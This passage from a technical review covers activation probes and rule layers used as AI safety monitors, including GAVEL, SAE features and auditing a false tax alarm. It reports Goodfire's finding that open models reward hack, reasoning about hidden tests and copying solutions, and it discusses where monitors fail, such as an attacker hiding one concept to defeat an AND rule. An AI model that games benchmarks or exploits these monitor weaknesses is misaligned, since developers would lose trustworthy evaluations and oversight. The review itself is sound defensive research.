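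The probe can also be combined with a language model. The system lets through prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends only the rest to Gemini. In the tests, sending 8 percent of prompts to Gemini gave a lower error than either monitor alone. Another setting still did better than Gemini Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Unlike Anthropic's system, this one flags a prompt with a very high probe score without a second check.

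Kramár and colleagues say these findings informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from test sets, not from Gemini's user traffic. The study also covers only prompts, so it doesn't test whether a probe could stop a reply partway through.

### Statements about newer models

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that classifiers detect cyber-related use of Fable 5 and pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. "Classifiers" could mean monitors of text, activations or both. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security software, says that for the later Claude Opus 5, a probe screens the activations for all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a language-model classifier. The design it describes is the one from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, applied to cyber misuse.

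Developers can tolerate more false alarms from a safeguard that hands the request to a weaker model than from one that refuses it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimates that Fable 5's safeguards for cyber, biology and frontier model work trigger on about 5 percent of a user's ordinary queries. In a later post on Opus 5, he says that model's classifiers trigger 85 percent less often, which would be about 0.75 percent of queries. These figures come from one writer, but even the lower one is 15 times the rate in Anthropic's test on Sonnet 4.5. A refusal rate measured for one subject and threshold is evidently a poor predictor of the rate for another.

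OpenAI also uses two stages for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, according to the 2025 system cards that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A fast classifier identifies content about biology, and a monitor that uses more compute then examines that content. The sentence they quote from the GPT-5 card describes a topic classifier and doesn't mention activations.

### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

Probes can also monitor what a model does without being asked. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, built probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by means its developers did not intend. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, did this in 50 to 96 percent of their attempts at three common agent benchmarks.

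Goodfire's examples include reasoning about hidden tests, copying a remembered solution and recognising that the task is an evaluation. A model could recognise an evaluation and still solve the task honestly. The figures also come from benchmarks, whose solutions a model may have memorised, so they don't indicate how often the same models cheat in ordinary use.

To find a direction for reward hacking, the researchers subtracted average activations on simple synthetic code examples. They then searched for internet texts that scored highly along that direction. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image program that hid information it would need later. This is good evidence that the direction represents cheating in general rather than a quirk of the code examples. It also suggests that a probe using this direction could raise false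 alarms, because a model processing such a text isn't cheating. An agent reviewing someone else's work for cheating might trigger the probe too.

According to Goodfire, the probes catch cases that language models miss when reading the agent's written reasoning, and work well on data outside their training set. The company proposes using them to pause a training run or to find faulty tasks that reward cheating. Goodfire sells a product called Silico, which has a version for language models, so it has a commercial interest in these results.

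Running such probes also takes engineering work that a text filter doesn't need. Goodfire had to modify the software that serves Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, to record the model's activations.

### Real traffic and undetected misuse

Only a company with many users can measure what a safeguard costs to run on live traffic and how often it interferes with users' requests. Anthropic could count refusals over a month of use, while GAVEL had to estimate false alarms from 1,000 public conversations.

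A refusal rate doesn't show how many refusals were correct. Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05 percent as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the refused queries may have been real attempts at misuse.

The refusal rate also doesn't measure how much misuse the system missed. Suppose 100 of the 500 refusals in a million exchanges were real misuse. If the system missed another 10 cases, it caught 91 percent of the misuse. If it missed 900, it caught 10 percent, and the refusal rate would be the same. Checking a random sample of the exchanges that weren't refused takes a lot of work when misuse is rare. If one exchange in 100,000 is a missed case, reviewers have to read about 300,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. An Anthropic risk report lists monitoring after the fact, access controls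 and a bug bounty alongside the company's real-time classifiers. These other measures could uncover some of the misuse the classifiers miss.

Outsiders can't easily repeat the measurements because they don't have the activations of Claude or Gemini, the private attack data or the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details to protect the system. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on open models and public data, so other researchers can check the methods, but not how well the deployed probes perform.

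### Written rules in production

Anthropic and Google DeepMind use explicit formulas to combine their monitors, such as a weighted sum of two scores. These formulas determine how much each monitor counts and when to run the one that needs more compute. They contain no concepts like "asking for personal information", so they aren't a policy that an operator could edit.

GAVEL, whose rules do express such a policy, was presented at Black Hat USA 2026, a computer security conference. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026), a summary of a Dark Reading article, described GAVEL on 29 July as still a research project.

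The companies may have chosen learned probes partly because of the threats they are guarding against. Rules on weapons change slowly, so there is relatively little benefit in being able to edit them without retraining. Attackers are also persistent, and a rule that joins several concepts with "and" fails if they can hide just one. A rule layer might better suit a bank that wants to keep its assistant within a frequently revised list of permitted topics.

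## What an auditor can check in a rule layer

A bank that uses a rule layer may have to explain to a customer or a regulator why its assistant refused a request. Rozenfeld and colleagues call GAVEL auditable because an operator can see which rule fired and on which tokens. This covers only some of the steps between the bank's policy and the refusal, and a mistake at any step can cause a wrong refusal or a missed scam.

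### The links between a policy and a refusal

GAVEL's rule against tax scams is Threaten AND Taxation. The table follows it from a policy the bank might have to the refusal.

| Link | What a person can read | What needs testing | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | "The assistant must not pose as the tax authority to threaten people" | Whether it covers the cases the bank cares about | The policy |
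| **Written rule** | Threaten AND Taxation | Whether it gives the right verdict on cases that people have judged | The rule and the definitions of its concepts |
| **Concept detector** | Each concept's name, definition and example texts | Whether it finds the concept in new conversations and ignores similar ones | The detector, and the guarded model or its recorded activations |
| **Threshold** | A number, such as 0.6 | Recall and false positives at that number | Scores on labelled conversations from the bank's own service |
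| **Log entry** | The rule, the concepts and the tokens | Whether running the conversation again gives the same entry | The conversation and the exact versions of the model, detector and rule |
| **Action** | "Refuse" | Whether the user actually received a refusal | The live service or a test account |

An auditor can find some faults in the rule just by reading it. The policy concerns posing as the tax authority, but the formula has no term for posing, so it also covers a crime story in which a gangster threatens a tax inspector.

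An auditor can learn little from the detector's weights but more from its training texts. Each text has a single label, so a threat that mentions the tax office is labeled Threaten and not Taxation. GAVEL's definition of Threaten gives legal and tax consequences as examples, so some texts labeled Threaten probably mention tax, and an auditor can count how many do.

Rozenfeld and colleagues set the thresholds using held-out misuse conversations and 20 verified conversations for each element. With so few verified conversations, even a detector that finds its element in all 20 could, at 95 percent confidence, be missing up to 14 percent of cases.

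The log shows where GAVEL's detector fired, but the words that triggered it may be elsewhere, because the detector processes five tokens at a time and each token's activations also reflect earlier text. An auditor can delete earlier sentences and run the conversation again to see whether the score changes. An auditor can't find missed scams in a log that contains only alarms, so the operator also needs to keep scores for a sample of conversations that triggered no rule.

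### Auditing a false alarm about tax

In its main results, GAVEL flagged 2 percent of the harmless conversations related to tax scams, or about ten of 500. The paper doesn't reproduce any of them, so the conversation and all the numbers in this audit are invented.

A self-employed customer asks the bank's assistant what happens if they file their tax return late. The assistant begins, "The tax office will charge a penalty, and the amount grows the longer you wait." The rule fires, and the customer gets a refusal. The log shows:

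| Element | Tokens | Highest score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Taxation** | "The tax office will charge" | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| **Threaten** | "a penalty, and the" | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Both scores are above their thresholds, so the software applied the formula correctly. The auditor then asks several people, who haven't seen the scores, whether each element is present. Taxation is clearly present. Threaten is harder to judge, because GAVEL defines it as "intimidation through threats" but lists tax consequences as an example. The assistant mentioned a tax consequence without intimidating anyone.

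If the reviewers decide that any warning about a penalty counts as a threat, the detector was right and the rule is too broad. Requiring Taxation as well gives little protection in a conversation about tax returns, where Taxation is almost always present. The bank could narrow the definition of Threaten, or make the rule apply only when the assistant also asks for money or personal information.

If they decide the warning isn't a threat, the fault lies in the detector or the threshold. To find out which, the auditor raises the threshold for Threaten to 0.7 and tests it on 100 tax scams and 500 harmless conversations about tax. The table shows two possible outcomes.

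| | Scams caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold 0.6** | 94 | 10 |
| **Threshold 0.7, outcome A** | 92 | 2 |
| **Threshold 0.7, outcome B** | 71 | 6 |

In outcome A, the threshold was too low, and raising it removes most of the false alarms while missing few additional threats. In outcome B, the detector gives warnings and threats similar scores, so moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The detector then needs retraining with lawful warnings as counterexamples, which GAVEL's standard training does not include.

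Raising the threshold for Threaten also affects GAVEL's rules against racist and anti-LGBTQ content, so the auditor has to test them again. These rules may miss few additional cases, since both also accept hate speech in place of a threat.

### The record a text classifier leaves

Suppose the bank gives the same rule and definitions to gpt-oss-safeguard. The model's record of the refusal might consist of the label "violation", the rule identifier "T1" and the sentence "The reply threatens the user with a tax penalty." An employee can immediately understand this record and see that the verdict is wrong. But OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning can be hallucinated, so the sentence may not describe how the model reached its verdict.

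GAVEL's log is more dependable on this point because the software computed the refusal from the recorded scores. The log still doesn't show why "a penalty, and the" scored 0.64.

An auditor can test a change of definition more easily with the text classifier than with GAVEL. The auditor can add "stating a lawful penalty is not a threat" to the classifier's policy, rerun the conversation and see whether the verdict changes. With GAVEL, the same change requires new example texts and retraining.

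Outsiders can also repeat a text classifier's check more easily than GAVEL's. For the text classifier, they need the transcript, the policy and the classifier, whose weights may be public. For GAVEL, they need the guarded model or a recording of its activations. On Mistral-7B, GAVEL uses layers 13 to 26, each with 4,096 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, the recording for a 3,000-token conversation takes up about 344 megabytes, while the text takes up roughly 12 kilobytes. An operator would probably save only the text and run the model again for an audit, which means keeping every old version of the model.

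A text-based system can keep a similar log if it checks for each concept separately. The bank could use a classifier to check whether the reply contains a threat and whether it concerns tax, then combine the results with the same formula. PL-Guard separates facts from rules in roughly this way.

### Whether labels match what features respond to

GAVEL's concepts have names before training, but people name the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) only after training, so a feature's name can be wrong from the start.

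Aswal and Hudelot used GPT-4.1 to pick out their 134 meaningful features, based on the 100 tokens each feature responded to most strongly. They then assigned harm categories to each feature by looking at the prompts that contained its top ten tokens. The categories included "Illegal and Dangerous Activities" for 131 of the 134 features.

These features may not follow the categories at all. If just under a third of the prompts belonged to that category, ten random prompts would include at least one from it about 98 percent of the time, which matches 131 out of 134. The researchers also trained the SAE and labelled its features using only harmful prompts, so the labels don't show whether a feature responds just as strongly to harmless text.

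Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined SAE features of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and found several ways in which labels can mislead:

- **Wrong label.** One feature picked out text about Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".
- **Label too broad.** A feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 in English. On French text this fell to 0.64, and the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all.
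- **Accidental success.** A feature distinguished AI-written from human-written text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, AI texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts with a space.

A high score on test data from the same source wouldn't reveal the punctuation problem, because the test data have the same quirk. The researchers also found the problem without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and seeing that punctuation scored highest. An auditor could do the same with each of GAVEL's elements and read the passages that score highest.

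### SAE features compared with ordinary probes

A feature with an imperfect label could still be useful in a rule if it detected violations better than an ordinary probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes/no classification tasks. They used validation data to choose the best method for each task, once from ordinary probes alone and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, but the average result on new data was slightly worse than with ordinary probes alone. Adding SAE probes also did not help overall when examples were scarce, unevenly divided between the classes or wrongly labelled. On eight datasets with altered test data, such as translations, ordinary probes generally did better.

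The SAE probes looked more promising when they used the highest value of each feature across all tokens, winning on 19.6 percent of datasets. That share fell to 8.7 percent when the researchers gave the ordinary probes access to all tokens as well. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising results disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

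Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 for detecting harmful intent in prompts, a task closer to what a safeguard does. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than an ordinary linear probe on unfamiliar datasets and jailbreaks. Further training the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

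Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on activations reconstructed from the SAE features, and these did worse on unfamiliar data too. The SAE had evidently lost some of the information needed to detect harmful intent, so a better rule over its features couldn't fully fix this. These results are a reason to build a rule layer from detectors trained on labelled examples, as GAVEL does. SAEs can still help check those examples. Smith and colleagues used one to find that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as closing brackets, and removed the difference.

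### Probes that learn surface patterns

Ordinary probes can also learn the wrong thing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of seven models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones. They then tested the probes on prompts from other datasets and on altered prompts. For example, they used GPT-4o to change "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", which keeps the sentence structure but removes the harm.

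| Test prompts | Correct answer | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **From the training datasets** | Harmful or harmless | Over 98% |
| **Harmful, from other datasets** | Harmful | 0–43% |
| **Harmful words replaced** | Harmless | 8–37% |
| **Harmful words replaced, then rephrased** | Harmless | 83–100% |

The probes flagged most of the harmless prompts that were structured like harmful ones, and rephrasing those prompts largely solved the problem. They also flagged 40 to 80 percent of safe questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". On the original data, a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases reached 84 to 100 percent accuracy, so the probes' high scores on that data are not evidence that they recognised harm.

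Wang and colleagues conclude that probes inherently learn surface patterns. Smith and colleagues' linear probes were nearly perfect on unfamiliar data, which contradicts this conclusion. Both groups tested on AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, so the test data alone can't explain the disagreement.

The training data probably explain much of it. Wang and colleagues trained on harmful questions and mostly harmless instructions in their tests on other datasets. A probe that had learned only to tell questions from instructions would miss AdvBench's harmful instructions. Smith and colleagues removed formatting differences and included harmless prompts that looked harmful. Wang and colleagues also report accuracy at a fixed threshold, so their probes may have ranked prompts better than these figures suggest.

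When asked directly, three of the models classified at least 96.5 percent of the original prompts correctly, so they could recognise harm that the probes missed. Wang and colleagues don't report how the models did on the altered prompts, however. An auditor of a rule layer can repeat the word-replacement test for each concept, for example by replacing "arrest you" with "refund you" in examples of Threaten.

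### Intent or topic

Many of GAVEL's definitions describe what is present in the text, although Rozenfeld and colleagues say its rules can "encode intent directly". Taxation means the presence of taxes or tax authorities, and Incorrect SQL Syntax means the presence of a faulty database query. The researchers explain that GAVEL passed a harmless SQL lesson because it checks whether a model is writing faulty code intentionally. But a security course that teaches how an attack works could contain the same elements as a real attack.

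Build Trust, which GAVEL defines as an attempt to build false credibility, refers to intent. A genuine tax adviser and a fraudster can both write "I am a certified adviser", and whether the claim is false depends on facts outside the conversation. If two people send a model identical text, one to train bank staff and the other to commit fraud, the activations are the same, so a detector can at most recognise a purpose that is evident in the conversation.

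Smith and colleagues tested whether linear probes can distinguish a harmful request from harmless use of the same words. They put harmful prompts inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the prompt or ignoring one item on a list. The training data included both tasks, and the test data had new ones, such as repeating the prompt in capitals or finding synonyms for its key words. A probe that responded only to the topic would have flagged all of these harmless tasks. The near-perfect results suggest that a linear probe can learn the distinction.

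For GAVEL's Threaten detector, an auditor could start with four sentences:

| | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| **About tax** | "Pay your tax today or we will arrest you." | "The tax office charges a penalty for late returns." |
| **Not about tax** | "Pay today or I will publish your photos." | "The library charges a fine for late books." |

A good detector fires on both threats but not on the other two sentences. If it fires on both sentences about tax, it is partly detecting the topic. An auditor can also test it on a fraud-prevention leaflet that quotes the threat of arrest. If the detector fires on the leaflet, it is responding to the wording of a threat, whether or not the model is making one.

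These tests change the text. To find out whether the model *uses* what the detector responds to, an auditor has to change the activations. Let *d* be a direction for threats with length 1. The auditor can remove it from an activation *h* while the model writes a threatening letter:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*) *d*.

Removing the direction *d* = (1, 0) from the activation *h* = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). If the model then stops making threats but still writes fluently about tax, the direction evidently contributes to threats. If the threats continue while the detector's score falls, the detector was responding to something that isn't necessary for making threats. The auditor can also add *d* during a harmless conversation and see whether the model starts to threaten the user or only talks more about penalties. Removing a random direction serves as a control, because any large change to the activations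 can spoil the text.

Wang and colleagues changed only the prompts, and Rozenfeld and colleagues evaluated only detection, so neither study shows whether the models use what the detectors respond to. Testing this by removing a direction from the activations would be harder with GAVEL than with a linear probe, because GAVEL's detector combines activations from many layers non-linearly and may still fire after the auditor removes one direction.

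### Keeping a rule layer up to date

GAVEL's rules and example texts don't refer to a particular model, so an operator can keep them when the model changes. Rozenfeld and colleagues used the same ones with versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. They found that smaller or weaker models sometimes gave noisier activations. For a new model, the operator has to:

1. run the example texts through the model and record its activations;
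2. choose which layers to use;
3. train the detector;
4. reset every threshold using labelled conversations;
5. test every rule again on both misuse and harmless conversations.

GAVEL's 23 elements have 300 example texts each, or 6,900 in total. If the model writes 50 tokens for each text at the speed measured for Mistral-7B, recording the activations takes only about three hours on one graphics card. People then have to investigate every rule whose results have changed.

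A new model with stricter safety training might refuse to revise the example texts that contain threats while its activations are being recorded. The detector could then learn to associate refusals with Threaten. An auditor should check what the new model wrote as well as the original texts.

It is less clear when a small update requires retraining the detector. Fine-tuning changes a model's activations, but the old detector may still work. Rozenfeld and colleagues don't test whether it does. An operator can run the same labelled conversations before and after each update and compare the scores as well as the verdicts. If the threshold is 0.6 and the average score for real threats falls from 0.9 to 0.7, most verdicts may still be right, but the average is now much closer to the threshold.

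A text filter needs no refitting when the guarded model changes, although its error rates can shift if the new model writes differently. With either a text filter or a rule layer, the operator also has to check the thresholds when users start asking about new subjects.

### Outside audits and user studies

Neither Rozenfeld and colleagues nor Aswal and Hudelot report an independent audit of their system or a study of people using its logs. GAVEL's evidence for interpretability is mainly example conversations and plots of each element's score by token. These show what information a reviewer would have, but not whether it helps them find a fault.

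A user study could test this by planting known faults, such as a rule that is too broad, a detector trained on mislabelled examples or a threshold that is too low. Some reviewers would get GAVEL's log for the resulting false alarms, and others would get a text classifier's explanation of its own false alarms. The researchers could then compare how often and how quickly each group found the fault. Some log entries should highlight the wrong tokens, to see whether reviewers notice or just trust the log. GAVEL's code, rules and example texts are public, so outsiders could run the study on an open model without the developers' help.
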